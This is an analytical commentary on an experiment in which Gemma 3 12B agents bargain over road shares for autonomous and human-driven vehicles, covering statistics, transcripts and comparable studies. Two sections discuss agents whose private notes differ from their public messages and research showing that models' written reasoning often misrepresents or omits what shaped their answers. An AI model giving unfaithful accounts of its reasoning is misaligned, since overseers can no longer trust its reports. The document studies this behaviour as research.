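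Pairs of aggressive agents agreed in fewer than a third of their negotiations. Rational caution about an unknown opponent could explain some late agreements, but so many failures to agree would be hard to explain unless stubbornness was common. The agents may have been stubborn because they were prompted to be assertive and stay in character. They only partly match Abreu and Gul's obstinate types, which never change their demands, because the agents often revised theirs and sometimes raised them.

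## What the language-model agents agreed on

The agents agreed in 750 of the 1,080 negotiations, or 69.4%. Zhou and colleagues found that the agreement rate varied widely across the four pairings of goals. Two fair agents almost always agreed, while two aggressive agents agreed less than a third of the time. Each cell in the table covers 135 negotiations.

| Pairing | Agreed, with traffic text | 95% interval | Agreed, without traffic text |
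|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 43 (31.85%) | 25–40% | 40 (29.63%) |
| Only the HVs' agent fair | 74 (54.81%) | 46–63% | 95 (70.37%) |
| Only the AVs' agent fair | 113 (83.70%) | 77–89% | 116 (85.93%) |
| Both fair | 134 (99.26%) | 96–100% | 135 (100%) |

*(The intervals are calculated from the counts and allow for chance variation between negotiations.)*

One fair agent was enough to raise the agreement rate, but it helped much more when it spoke for the AVs.

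### Road that nobody claimed

Two fair agents often agreed on a division that wasted road. With the traffic text, 98 of their 134 agreements passed the utilisation test, which requires the two claims to cover more than 80% of the road. The other 36 left at least a fifth of it empty. When two aggressive agents agreed, they claimed 96% of the road on average, and 42 of their 43 agreements passed. A failed negotiation also fails the test, so the pass rate across each pair's 135 negotiations was 73% for the fair pair and 31% for the aggressive pair. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off in which mutual concessions make agreement easier but can leave road unallocated.

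Under these rules, road that the second agent leaves unclaimed benefits nobody. If both agents claim 0.4, their agreement narrowly fails the test, because the claims must add up to more than 0.8. The agents in the printed negotiations mostly claim round numbers, so counting a sum of exactly 0.8 as a pass might change the results noticeably.

The density scale may also have encouraged low claims. The two densities add up to at most 1, as compatible road shares do, so a modest agent might claim a share equal to its own density. At densities of 0.2 and 0.3, two such agents would agree at once and leave half the road empty. If this happened often, most of the unused road would occur in light traffic. Zhou and colleagues do not break down the fair pair's unused road by density.

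How much the waste matters depends on how much value is lost to delay. After four rounds, the fallback is worth only 0.6561 of the road, so an immediate agreement on 70% is worth more to the two populations together than a deadlock, even though both fail the test. Without discounting for delay, the aggressive pair would come out ahead, since it used 98.7% of the road on average, counting the fallback allocations, compared with at most 94.7% for the fair pair. Discounting lowers the aggressive pair's figure to about 75%.

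### Equal and unequal densities

With the traffic text, two aggressive agents agreed in only 1 of 15 negotiations at equal densities, compared with 42 of 120 at unequal ones. When both densities were 0.3, all three negotiations failed, but at 0.2 for AVs and 0.3 for HVs, all three reached agreement in the first round. Zhou and colleagues suggest that competing claims are harder to reconcile when the populations are similar in size. Unequal densities give both agents a reason to expect unequal shares; without that reason, an aggressive agent needs another argument for taking more than half.

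The November paper presents this pairing as a representative competitive setting, but the same two aggressive agents behaved differently without the traffic text. Across the whole experiment, 69 of the 120 equal-density negotiations ended in agreement, and 65 of those agreements came from the other seven conditions. That leaves 4 agreements in 15 equal-density negotiations for the pair without the traffic text. The same subtraction for unequal densities leaves 36 in 120, so the gap in agreement rates almost disappears.

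| Pairing | Equal densities, with text | Unequal, with text | Equal densities, without text | Unequal, without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 7% | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| Only the HVs' agent fair | 47% | 56% | 60% | 72% |
| Only the AVs' agent fair | 60% | 87% | 60% | 89% |
| Both fair | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

*(Each equal-density figure comes from 15 negotiations and each unequal-density figure from 120.)*

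The text may make equal densities harder for aggressive agents, because it gives the HVs' agent an argument for more than half of the road. The difference between 1 and 4 agreements out of 15 could easily be chance, but the wider pattern is more convincing. Agreement was less common at equal densities in all six conditions with at least one aggressive agent, with 39 agreements in 90 negotiations (43%) against 442 in 720 (61%) at unequal densities. But only five of the 45 traffic states have equal densities.

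### How the aggressive agents divided the road

Zhou and colleagues examined the division only for the 43 agreements between aggressive agents with the traffic text. They left out the failed negotiations, in which the program set the shares. The AVs' share rose with their proportion of the traffic (rank correlation 0.935). A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a higher proportion of AVs always went with a larger share for them.

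However, the agents gave the sparser population more of the road than its share of the traffic. On average, AVs received 4.6 percentage points more than their proportional share when they were the sparser population and 9.1 points less when they were the denser one. For example, if AVs made up 70% of the traffic, a typical agreement would give them about 61% of the road.

As the sparser class, HVs seem to have done about as well as AVs did in the same position. Agreements left about 4% of the road unclaimed on average. If that also held when AVs were denser, the sparser HVs received about 0.05 more than their proportional share.

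Zhou and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.788 between the AVs' gain over their proportional share and how far their density exceeds the HVs'. This adds little, because the gain is calculated by subtracting the AVs' proportion of the traffic, so even agents that ignored density and always split the road in half would produce a strong negative correlation. Together, the two correlations place the agreements somewhere between equal halves and a proportional division.

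The agents may have reached this outcome by compromising between the two ideas of fairness, or the denser population's agent may have given up some road to avoid delay. Backward induction predicts a deviation in the same direction, of about 0.08 each way averaged over all the unequal traffic states and both speaking orders. The similarity is weak evidence that the agents reasoned by backward induction, since they failed to agree in most of the negotiations that rational agents would have settled.

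### What the traffic text changed

When only the HVs' agent was fair, the traffic text lowered the agreement rate from 70.37% to 54.81%. In the other three pairings, the text changed the rate by less than three percentage points. When both agents were fair, the text raised the share of negotiations in which they passed the road utilisation test from 56.30% to 72.59%.

Both effects could have the same cause. According to Zhou and colleagues, the fair HVs' agent used the text to justify larger claims, citing safety buffers and human drivers' variable reaction times. A larger claim can push the total above 1 and prevent agreement when the opponent is aggressive, but it uses road that would otherwise be wasted when the opponent is fair and leaves some unclaimed. Suppose the text raises the HVs' claim from 0.35 to 0.45. If the AVs' agent claims 0.6, the total rises from 0.95 to 1.05 and the agreement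 is lost. If it claims 0.4, the total rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and the agreement now passes the test.

This would also explain why the text made little difference when the HVs' agent was aggressive, since that agent had a reason to claim a lot of road anyway. The average claims in each condition would test this explanation directly, but the published results do not include them.

When only the HVs' agent was fair, most of the lost agreements were in traffic where HVs were denser than AVs. The text reduced agreements there from 51 to 38 out of 60, compared with a fall from 35 to 29 out of 60 where AVs were denser and from 9 to 7 out of 15 at equal densities. In HV-dominated traffic, the HVs' proportional share is already more than half, so adding a safety margin leaves the aggressive AVs' agent with particularly little.

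Removing the text also changed another part of the instructions. The agents are told to base their arguments on the two densities and the traffic knowledge when the text is included, but only on the densities when it is removed. They may have agreed more often because they had just one kind of evidence to argue from, rather than because they lacked any particular fact about HVs. Replacing the traffic text with neutral information of equal length would help separate these explanations.

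### Agreement at once or not at all

The published averages show that agreements came almost immediately. With the traffic text, negotiations between two aggressive agents lasted 3.77 rounds on average, or 509 rounds across all 135 negotiations. The 92 failures lasted five rounds each, for a total of 460. That leaves 49 rounds for the 43 agreements, or about 1.14 each. Since every agreement takes at least one round, at most six can have taken more than one.

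The same calculation works for the other pairings. The last column gives the largest possible number of late agreements among negotiations that went past the first round.

| Pairing, with traffic text | Average rounds, all negotiations | Rounds per agreement | Late agreements, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 3.77 | 1.14 | 6 of 98 |
| Only the HVs' agent fair | 2.82 | 1.03 | 2 of 63 |
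| Only the AVs' agent fair | 1.77 | 1.14 | 16 of 38 |
| Both fair | 1.10 | 1.07 | 10 of 11 |

If two aggressive agents did not agree in the first round, they had at most about a 6% chance of agreeing later. The chance was even smaller when a fair agent for the HVs faced an aggressive agent for the AVs. Four more rounds of messages, a growing penalty for delay and a last-round warning about the fallback led to agreement in almost none of these negotiations. Two fair agents rarely needed a second round, but when they did, they nearly always reached agreement.

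Turn counts in the October paper imply that at least 671 of the 750 agreements, nearly nine in ten, came in the first round. The whole experiment took 4,958 turns, or 2,479 rounds of two turns each. The 330 failures used 1,650 rounds, leaving 829 for the agreements, or about 1.11 each. That is 79 more rounds than agreements, so at most 79 agreements could have taken more than one round.

In the first round, each agent speaks once, and only the second hears from its opponent before speaking. Most agreements therefore depended on whether the second agent's first claim fitted into the road that the first had left, and involved no exchange of concessions. The printed negotiation, in which two fair agents lower their claims over three rounds, is an exception even among fair agents. Rational agents would settle in the first round every time.

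Language models can negotiate more gradually in other settings. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and took 2.98 rounds on average, which means many agreements must have come after the first round. These agents were given formulas for profit and the road agents were not, so the difference may come from the task as well as the models.

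### How precise the results are

Each traffic state had only three negotiations, so the results for any single state are mostly noise. The agreement rates over all 45 states are more reliable but still quite uncertain. For two aggressive agents given the traffic text, the 95% interval is about 25% to 40%. The same pair reached 1 agreement in 15 negotiations at equal densities, which gives an interval of about 1% to 30%. This overlaps with the interval for unequal densities, 27% to 44%. If it made no difference whether the densities were equal, 15 negotiations drawn at random from the 135 would include at most one agreement about one time in fifty.

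These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual textbook formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends them, along with Bayesian methods, for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The textbook formula is badly inaccurate near 0% and 100%. The fair pair agreed in all 135 negotiations, and for that result the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 97% to 100%.

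The simple intervals are also calculated as if every negotiation were independent. This is reasonable for estimating the average over exactly these 45 states, but it makes the intervals too narrow for conclusions about traffic in general, because negotiations at the same densities tend to turn out alike. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one passage of text. In the extreme case, where all three negotiations in a state always had the same outcome, the 135 negotiations would carry only as much information as 45, and the interval for the aggressive pair would widen to between 20% and 46%.

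The main differences between the pairings are large enough to hold despite this uncertainty. Even the wider interval for two aggressive agents lies far below the results for two fair agents. The effects of the traffic text are less certain. When only the HVs' agent was fair, the text lowered the agreement rate by 15.6 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 to 27 points. It raised the fair pair's utilisation rate by 16.3 points, with an interval of about 5 to 27. Both effects are probably real, but they could be much smaller or larger than the published figures.

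These intervals do not account for the choice of model or how it was run. All the results come from Gemma 3 12B, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other models and prompts might produce different patterns. They ran the model through a program called Ollama and did not set any text-generation parameters. The fixed random seed they report determined only which agent spoke first.

They therefore probably used Ollama's default settings. Ollama's page for *gemma3:4b*, a smaller version of the model, lists a temperature of 1 and a limit of 64 candidates for each next word or part of a word. At that temperature, the program picks among the candidates at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them, so the same prompt can lead to different claims in different runs. The page also lists a compressed copy of the model that stores most of its parameters in about four bits each.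 A lower temperature or an uncompressed copy might change how often the agents agree, and nobody could reproduce the experiment exactly without knowing these settings.

### The wording of the aggressive role

A fair agent seems to help the two sides reach agreement more when it represents the AVs. With the traffic text, the agreement rate was 83.70% when only the AVs' agent was fair and 54.81% when only the HVs' agent was, a gap of 28.9 points. Without the text, the gap was 15.6 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the text.

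The remaining gap could come from the harsher goal of the AVs' agent ("even if this harms" HVs) when only the HVs' agent is fair. The prompts also describe the two aggressive agents differently. The HVs' agent is "willing to bargain aggressively", which mentions bargaining, while the AVs' agent is "trying to get as much road share as possible". The harsher prompt appears both with and without the traffic text, so it could contribute to both gaps.

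When both agents are aggressive, their prompts match, and their roles seem to matter little. Subtracting from the published totals shows that two aggressive agents agreed in about 39 of 120 negotiations in each case, whether HVs or AVs were denser. Roles could still matter in the mixed pairings, where a fair agent might treat the interests of human drivers differently from those of AVs.

Such wording can have large effects, as other experiments show. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had language-model buyers and sellers bargain over consumer products. Describing the agents to themselves in terms such as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" cut the agreement rate from 37% to 1% for GPT-4o and from 18% to 0% for DeepSeek V3.1. The agents still made counteroffers but rarely accepted one. More neutral descriptions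 of the same trait had a smaller effect. These instructions are much harsher than the ones in the road experiment, so the effect there cannot be assumed to be as large.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every agent was described as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff. Changing the format of this description between prose, a list and a table shifted the apparent equilibrium, even though the meaning stayed the same.

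Giving the AVs' agent the milder wording and the HVs' agent the harsher one would largely show whether role or wording caused the difference between them. The difference would remain if it came from their roles and reverse if it came from the wording.

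## What the negotiation transcripts show

In their October paper, Zhou and colleagues classified all 4,958 turns in the 1,080 negotiations by action and attitude. The action label records whether the agent made a first offer or, since its previous turn, raised, lowered or kept its public claim. Each public message and each private note gets one of six attitude labels, which describe how the agent treats its opponent in words.

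| Attitude | What the text does |
|---|---|
| **Acknowledge** | Accepts that the opponent's point or need is valid |
| **Evidence** | Gives reasons for the agent's own position |
| **Ignore** | Passes over the opponent's point |
| **Dismiss** | Calls the opponent's position or reasoning wrong or unreasonable |
| **Push** | Presses the opponent to change its position |
| **Threat** | Warns that the agent will make things worse unless the opponent gives way |

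A message that does several of these things usually gets the most confrontational label that applies. For example, a message that grants the opponent's point and then asks the opponent to claim less counts as Push.

The action labels can be calculated from the claims, but the attitude labels require judgement. Gemma 3 12B, the model that did the bargaining, also assigned the attitudes. Zhou and colleagues read 150 turns to interpret the results, but they do not report how often human readers would have chosen the same labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models. Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one, and the risk of a wrong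 conclusion was lower for large effects.

### Reciprocity and escalation

Zhou and colleagues looked for two patterns in consecutive turns. In constructive reciprocity, one agent gives evidence or acknowledges a point, and the other replies with an acknowledgement. In conflict escalation, one agent pushes or dismisses, and the other responds by raising its claim. The table shows the number of negotiations in which each pattern occurred at least once.

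| Pattern | 750 agreements | 330 breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| **Constructive reciprocity** | 371 (49.5%) | 65 (19.7%) |
| **Conflict escalation** | 20 (2.7%) | 330 (100%) |

The difference in escalation between breakdowns and agreements is largely due to how escalation is defined. It means raising an earlier claim, so it can't happen before the second round. Every breakdown lasted five rounds, but based on the turn counts, at most 79 agreements went past the first. Escalation occurred in 20 agreements, which is at least a quarter of those in which it was possible.

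Suppose that every turn from the second round onwards had a 40% chance of being an escalation, whatever the eventual outcome. A breakdown has eight such turns, so about 98% of breakdowns would contain at least one escalation. If 79 of the 750 agreements ended in the second round, with two such turns each, and the rest ended in the first, 64% of those 79 would contain an escalation, which is less than 7% of all agreements. The rates would be about 98% for breakdowns and 7% for agreements even though the agents behaved identically. Zhou and colleagues caution that the figures depend on how many opportunities to escalate each negotiation offered.

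They also report that agents reacted differently to a Push in breakdowns than in agreements. In breakdowns, the responding agent raised its claim 67% of the time and lowered it 24% of the time. In agreements, it raised its claim 42% of the time and lowered it 52% of the time. Part of this difference is also automatic, because agents can reach a late agreement only if one of them has lowered a claim. When they agree in the second round, at least one of that round's two claims must have fallen.

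The breakdown figures still show that the agents usually changed their claims after a Push, more often away from agreement than towards it.

The difference in length has the opposite effect on constructive reciprocity. A breakdown has nine replies in which an acknowledgement could occur, and most agreements have only one. Reciprocity was still more common in agreements, so the percentages understate the association.

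This does not show that polite replies produced the agreements. In a one-round agreement, the second agent's acknowledgement comes with the claim that ends the negotiation, so it cannot have made the first agent more willing to compromise. At least 292 of the 371 agreements with reciprocity took one round. The agents' goals also affect both what they say and whether they agree. Fair agents reached agreement far more often than aggressive ones, and their instructions to value fairness may well have made them acknowledge the other agent more often. Comparing agreements with breakdowns within each pairing would reduce this problem.

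### A deadlock between aggressive agents

Zhou and colleagues print two negotiations in full. In the first discussed here, both agents were aggressive, and the density was 0.7 for AVs and 0.2 for HVs. The AVs' agent spoke first in every round. The last two columns give what each population would have received, after discounting for delay, if the HVs' agent had claimed only what was left.

| Round | AVs' claim | Left for HVs | HVs' claim | Value to AVs | Value to HVs |
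|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.720 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.608 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.510 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.426 | 0.230 |
| Fallback | 0.778 | 0.222 | – | 0.510 | 0.146 |

The HVs' agent made a clear mistake in the last round. It could have taken 0.35 of the road, but it claimed 0.50 and received 0.222. It had seen its opponent's final claim and had the fallback formula in its instructions, so it could calculate both outcomes. It wrote in its private note that settling for 0.50 "ensures we avoid the worst possible fallback outcome", but that claim made the fallback certain.

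The earlier refusals by the HVs' agent make more sense. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting a round is worthwhile only if the share on offer grows by more than 11%. The share left for the HVs grew by a third after the first round and by a sixth after the fourth, so the agent gained by holding out for four rounds, but it then refused the best offer it had received.

The AVs' agent also acted against its own interest. Its last claim of 0.65 was below its fallback of 0.778, so it did better because its opponent refused. It seems to have been aware of this, since it mentioned "a potential settlement below our fallback" in its note. By the fourth round, its claim was already worth no more than the fallback would be a round later, yet it lowered the claim again. It had written in the third round that HVs could not reasonably occupy a third of the road, but two rounds later it offered them slightly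 more than that.

The agents sometimes misdescribed their own claims. The HVs' agent said it was maintaining its position when it raised its claim from 0.30 to 0.35, and again when it raised it to 0.40. The AVs' agent wrote that its claim "remains at 0.80" just after lowering it from 0.85. Because one agent gave up 0.05 each round and the other asked for 0.05 more, the sum of their claims stayed at 1.15.

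### A late agreement between fair agents

In the other printed negotiation, both agents had fair goals, and the densities were 0.6 for the AVs and 0.3 for the HVs. This time, the HVs' agent spoke first. The values again show what each population would have received if the second agent had accepted what was left.

| Round | HVs' claim | Left for AVs | AVs' claim | Value to AVs | Value to HVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
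| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.563 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.527 | 0.284 |

The agents settled in the third round, but both populations would have done better if the AVs' agent had accepted the opening offer. Holding out raised the AVs' share from 0.60 to 0.65, but the delay reduced the value of their share from 0.60 to 0.527. The HVs lost even more. The share offered to the AVs grew by only about 4% a round, when it needed to grow by 11% to make waiting worthwhile. Neither agent mentioned the loss from delay in any note or message.

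These agents had instructions to be fair, not to maximise their shares, so failing to maximise is not in itself a mistake. The AVs made up two thirds of the traffic, so their agent could reasonably have considered 0.65 fairer than 0.60. But the delay left both populations with less, so an agent could prefer the later agreement as fairer only if it cared about the proportions and not about how much each side received.

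The AVs' agent also interpreted concessions as bad faith. When the HVs' agent lowered its claim to 0.375, the AVs' agent wrote that its opponent was "not genuinely seeking a balanced outcome" and raised its own private target from 0.65 to 0.675. After the next concession, it suspected a strategy. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes a related problem in 160 simulated negotiations. Changing only an agent's own stake changed what the agent believed its partner wanted. That experiment tested beliefs about preferences, not sincerity, but a similar bias could explain why the AVs' agent was suspicious.

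### Private notes and public messages

Agents expressed the same attitude in their private note and public message in only 44.5% of turns. When the private attitude was Evidence, the public one usually was too (82.2%). A private Acknowledge became Evidence in public about as often as it stayed Acknowledge. A private Dismiss became a public Push in 40.2% of cases, and a private Push became a public Dismiss in 31.1%.

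Zhou and colleagues compared private targets with public claims for five common combinations in which an agent's private and public attitudes differed. The two numbers were usually the same even though the attitudes were not. For four of the combinations, they were identical in 72% to 89% of turns. For the fifth, private Dismiss followed by public Acknowledge, they were identical in 52% of turns, and the public claim was lower than the private target in 39.5%. Zhou and colleagues call this strategic softening. In the turns they read, some agents privately described an opponent as unreasonable, wrote that they wanted to "show flexibility", and then sent a conciliatory message.

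Some of the mismatches could come from differences in labelling, since the model labelled notes and messages under separate instructions. A public message counts as Push if it asks the opponent to give way, but a private note counts only if the agent states that it wants to make the opponent change. A note is less likely to contain a request because it isn't addressed to the opponent.

Labelling errors would lower the match rate further. Even if the true attitudes always matched, labels that each had an independent 80% chance of being right would match only about 65% of the time. The overall rate also mostly reflects failed negotiations, because the 330 that broke down contain two thirds of all the turns.

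In the five combinations, agents publicly claimed more than their private target in less than 9% of turns, whereas people who haggle usually ask for more than they hope to get. When the claim and the target differed, the claim was usually lower. This makes the private targets hard to understand as targets, because under the rules an agent that reaches an agreement receives exactly what it claimed, so claiming less than the target guarantees missing it. In the deadlock, the HVs' agent claimed 0.10 less than its target for four rounds in a row.

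The agents also seem to have confused the two channels. In the third round of the fair negotiation, the HVs' agent wrote that it was reducing its private bid "to signal" that the other side had to move, although its opponent could not see that bid. If the model did not reliably distinguish private from public information, some of the differences between the two channels may be accidents of text generation rather than strategy.

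### Do the private notes reveal the agents' reasons?

Zhou and colleagues treat the notes as generated text, not as direct observations of how the model decides. The output order supports this caution, because their instructions list the private target first, followed by the note, the public claim and the public message. A language model writes from left to right, so if Gemma followed this order, it chose the target before it wrote the explanation. The note could still have influenced the public claim, which comes after it, and later rounds, where each agent sees its earlier notes again.

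The reasoning a model writes before its answer may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what led to the answer, because the model may have largely settled on one beforehand. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on questions with two possible answers. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The classifier predicted the final answer well on most tasks, but less well on logic problems, where reasoning also helped the models most. When the researchers altered the internal activity to favour a wrong answer, the models sometimes invented facts to support it, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found similar early commitments in reasoning models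 deciding whether to use a software tool.

Models can also omit things that influenced them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Tests in 2025 had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. By a simpler keyword count, the models in Young's study acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. A private text may therefore reveal more than a public one and still be incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even without prompts designed to produce it.

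Explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its decisions in similar cases. For Gemma 3 12B, one of the 18 models tested, explanations raised the accuracy of other models' predictions from 71.6% to 81.2%, removing about a third of their errors. On moral dilemmas, however, Gemma's explanations increased errors by 30%. The road negotiations mix factual arguments about traffic with judgements about fairness, so neither result applies to them directly.

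Patterns across many notes may be more reliable than any single note. In the supply-chain experiment by Liang and Xu, buyers had a reason to prove their demand was low but to hide it if it was high. A classification of the agents' reasoning found attempts to signal demand in an average of 64.7% of low-demand buyers' turns and 21.9% of high-demand buyers' turns. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also found that private reasoning changed in regular ways with the rules of the game, though it too treats the reasoning as text produced under instructions. A comparable check in the road experiment would be whether agents mention the fallback in their notes more often as the deadline approaches.

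Even an accurate note would not guarantee a sensible claim. The HVs' agent in the deadlock recognised that the fallback was bad for it and then caused it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this a "knowing-doing gap". The model it tested had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The model's written calculations identified the right option 89% of the time, but it did not reliably choose that option. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar gap between models' internal representations and their actions. They estimated what three open-weight models internally represented about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or strategy. These representations were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five tests, and acting optimally on them would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games.

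*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents who received information about their partner's preferences described those preferences accurately but did not reliably use them to make better offers. More capable models can also miss good deals that are available to them. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave bargaining agents each other's exact valuations. Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 then proposed more balanced prices than they did with less information, but their final outcomes, counting failures to agree, were worse.

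Researchers could directly test whether an agent's private note affects its public claim by replacing the note with one from another negotiation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment in simple grid worlds. When the experimenters transplanted part of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act, its action followed the transplanted text. If the road agents' claims also followed the substituted notes, the notes would be part of how the agents decide, even if they did not describe the whole process. Each substitution would need many repetitions, because the same prompt can produce different claims and, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, different explanations.

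## Other experiments with bargaining and driving language models

When both road agents were aggressive, they agreed in about 30% of their negotiations. In most other bargaining experiments, language models reach a deal more than 90% of the time. The deadlocks could come from Gemma 3 12B, the prompts or the rules of the game.

### Agreement is the norm

Agents described as aggressive can still reach deals. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model from 2023, haggle over the price of one item. The seller knew only its own cost, and the buyer knew only what the item was worth to it. The instructions described each agent as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". When a deal could benefit both, the agents traded about 92% of the time, usually at a price near the midpoint between cost and value.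 This rate exceeds the roughly 74% that theory allows in related theoretical models, perhaps because the agents exploited their private information less than rational bargainers would.

Newer models reach agreement at similar rates. *PieArena* (2026) has them negotiate several issues at once. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) pairs buyers and sellers with private valuations. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models run an online business for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers.

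| Study | Models | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | about 92% |
| Liang and Xu | Nine models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 | 98.9% |
| *PieArena* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.1% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 97.6% |
| *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% as buyer, 91.7% as seller |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 | at least 96% |
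| Zhou and colleagues, both agents aggressive | Gemma 3 12B | 30–32% |

*(The E-Commerce Bench figure covers negotiations with honest suppliers that the models saw through to the end.)*

Part of the gap probably comes from what bargainers get when they fail to agree. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues and by Liang and Xu, they get nothing. On the road, an aggressive agent that gives no weight to delay can refuse every offer and still get its fallback share.

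How agents accept an offer may matter too. Deng and colleagues' agents could answer "accept", whereas a road agent can accept only by lowering its own claim to fit the offer. Running the road negotiations with an explicit option to accept would show how many of the deadlocks depend on this rule.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games with neutral instructions. One of these, the Nash demand game, uses nearly the same rule as the road and works like the earlier example of two people claiming shares of $100. When different models played each other, their average demands fell between 32% and 51%, so most pairs of typical demands would total no more than 100% on the first try.

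Anthropic's models demanded only 32% to 41% of the sum. Two agents making such claims would agree at once and leave 18% to 36% unclaimed. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of waste between fair agents. Models without a persona therefore seem to bargain more like the fair road agents than the aggressive ones.

### Generous offers and rigid positions

Language models can also give too much away. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with specially programmed agents. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody, but each player has a private value, between $0.10 and $1.00, for each other colour. If a player who values a blue chip at $0.20 trades it for a green chip from a player who values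 it at $0.90, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. The players make nine proposals in all and send no messages.

Each group had three players of the same kind. The researchers compared each group's total gain with the largest total possible without leaving anyone worse off than at the start.

| Players | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |
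| Programmed agents | 74–80% |

People and GPT-4o gained about the same amount but traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed more trades that would lose them money than people did. Other language models usually accepted these offers. The models therefore used up chips early and could not take better trades later.

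The programmed agents started from the known distribution of values, revised their estimates after every response, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. Other players often refused these trades, yet the groups of programmed agents gained the most in total. Accurate self-interest thus served the group better than generosity did. The comparison favours the programmed agents, because Qian and colleagues wrote them for this one game.

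Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), found the opposite fault. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each negotiator's sequence of offers to measure when it conceded and how rigid it was. People adjusted smoothly to the situation, while four language models opened near one extreme of the range of possible agreements and then moved toward a fixed point, regardless of their bargaining power.

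The two results may differ because the agents were bargaining over different things. In the chip game, many trades benefit both sides, and a player whose offer fails can propose a different trade. In haggling over a single price, any concession by one party is a gain for the other. Dividing a road by a single number is more like haggling over a price. In the printed deadlock, the AVs' agent made steady concessions that resemble the rigid pattern.

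Liang and Xu's agents bargained more flexibly but took too long, averaging 2.98 rounds where fully rational agents would need 1.25. Their contracts captured 95.4% of the possible profit before discounting, but only 66.2% after discounting for delay. The most capable models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the least capable. Even strong models therefore commonly take too many rounds, but the road agents were unusual in settling in the first round or not at all.

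Another recurring pattern is that agreements fall between an equal split and the split theory predicts. When Liang and Xu's sellers were much more patient than the buyers, theory predicted that the buyers would get 13% of the profit, but they got 40.2%. When the buyers were much more patient, the prediction was 91%, and they got 70.9%. The aggressive road agents' agreements also fell between an equal split and one proportional to density.

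Experiments differ on how much going first helps. In the road game, the same agent leads every round, so with a discount factor of 0.9, going first should be worth about a third of the road to a rational agent. In Rubinstein's game, where the players take turns proposing, it would be worth only about 5% of the total. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, sellers always made the first offer and benefited from it when both sides knew each other's valuations. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers with private information about demand got 54.1% of the profit when they went first and 52.8% when they went second. The road agents know the traffic densities but not each other's goals, so neither result is enough to predict how much going first would help them.

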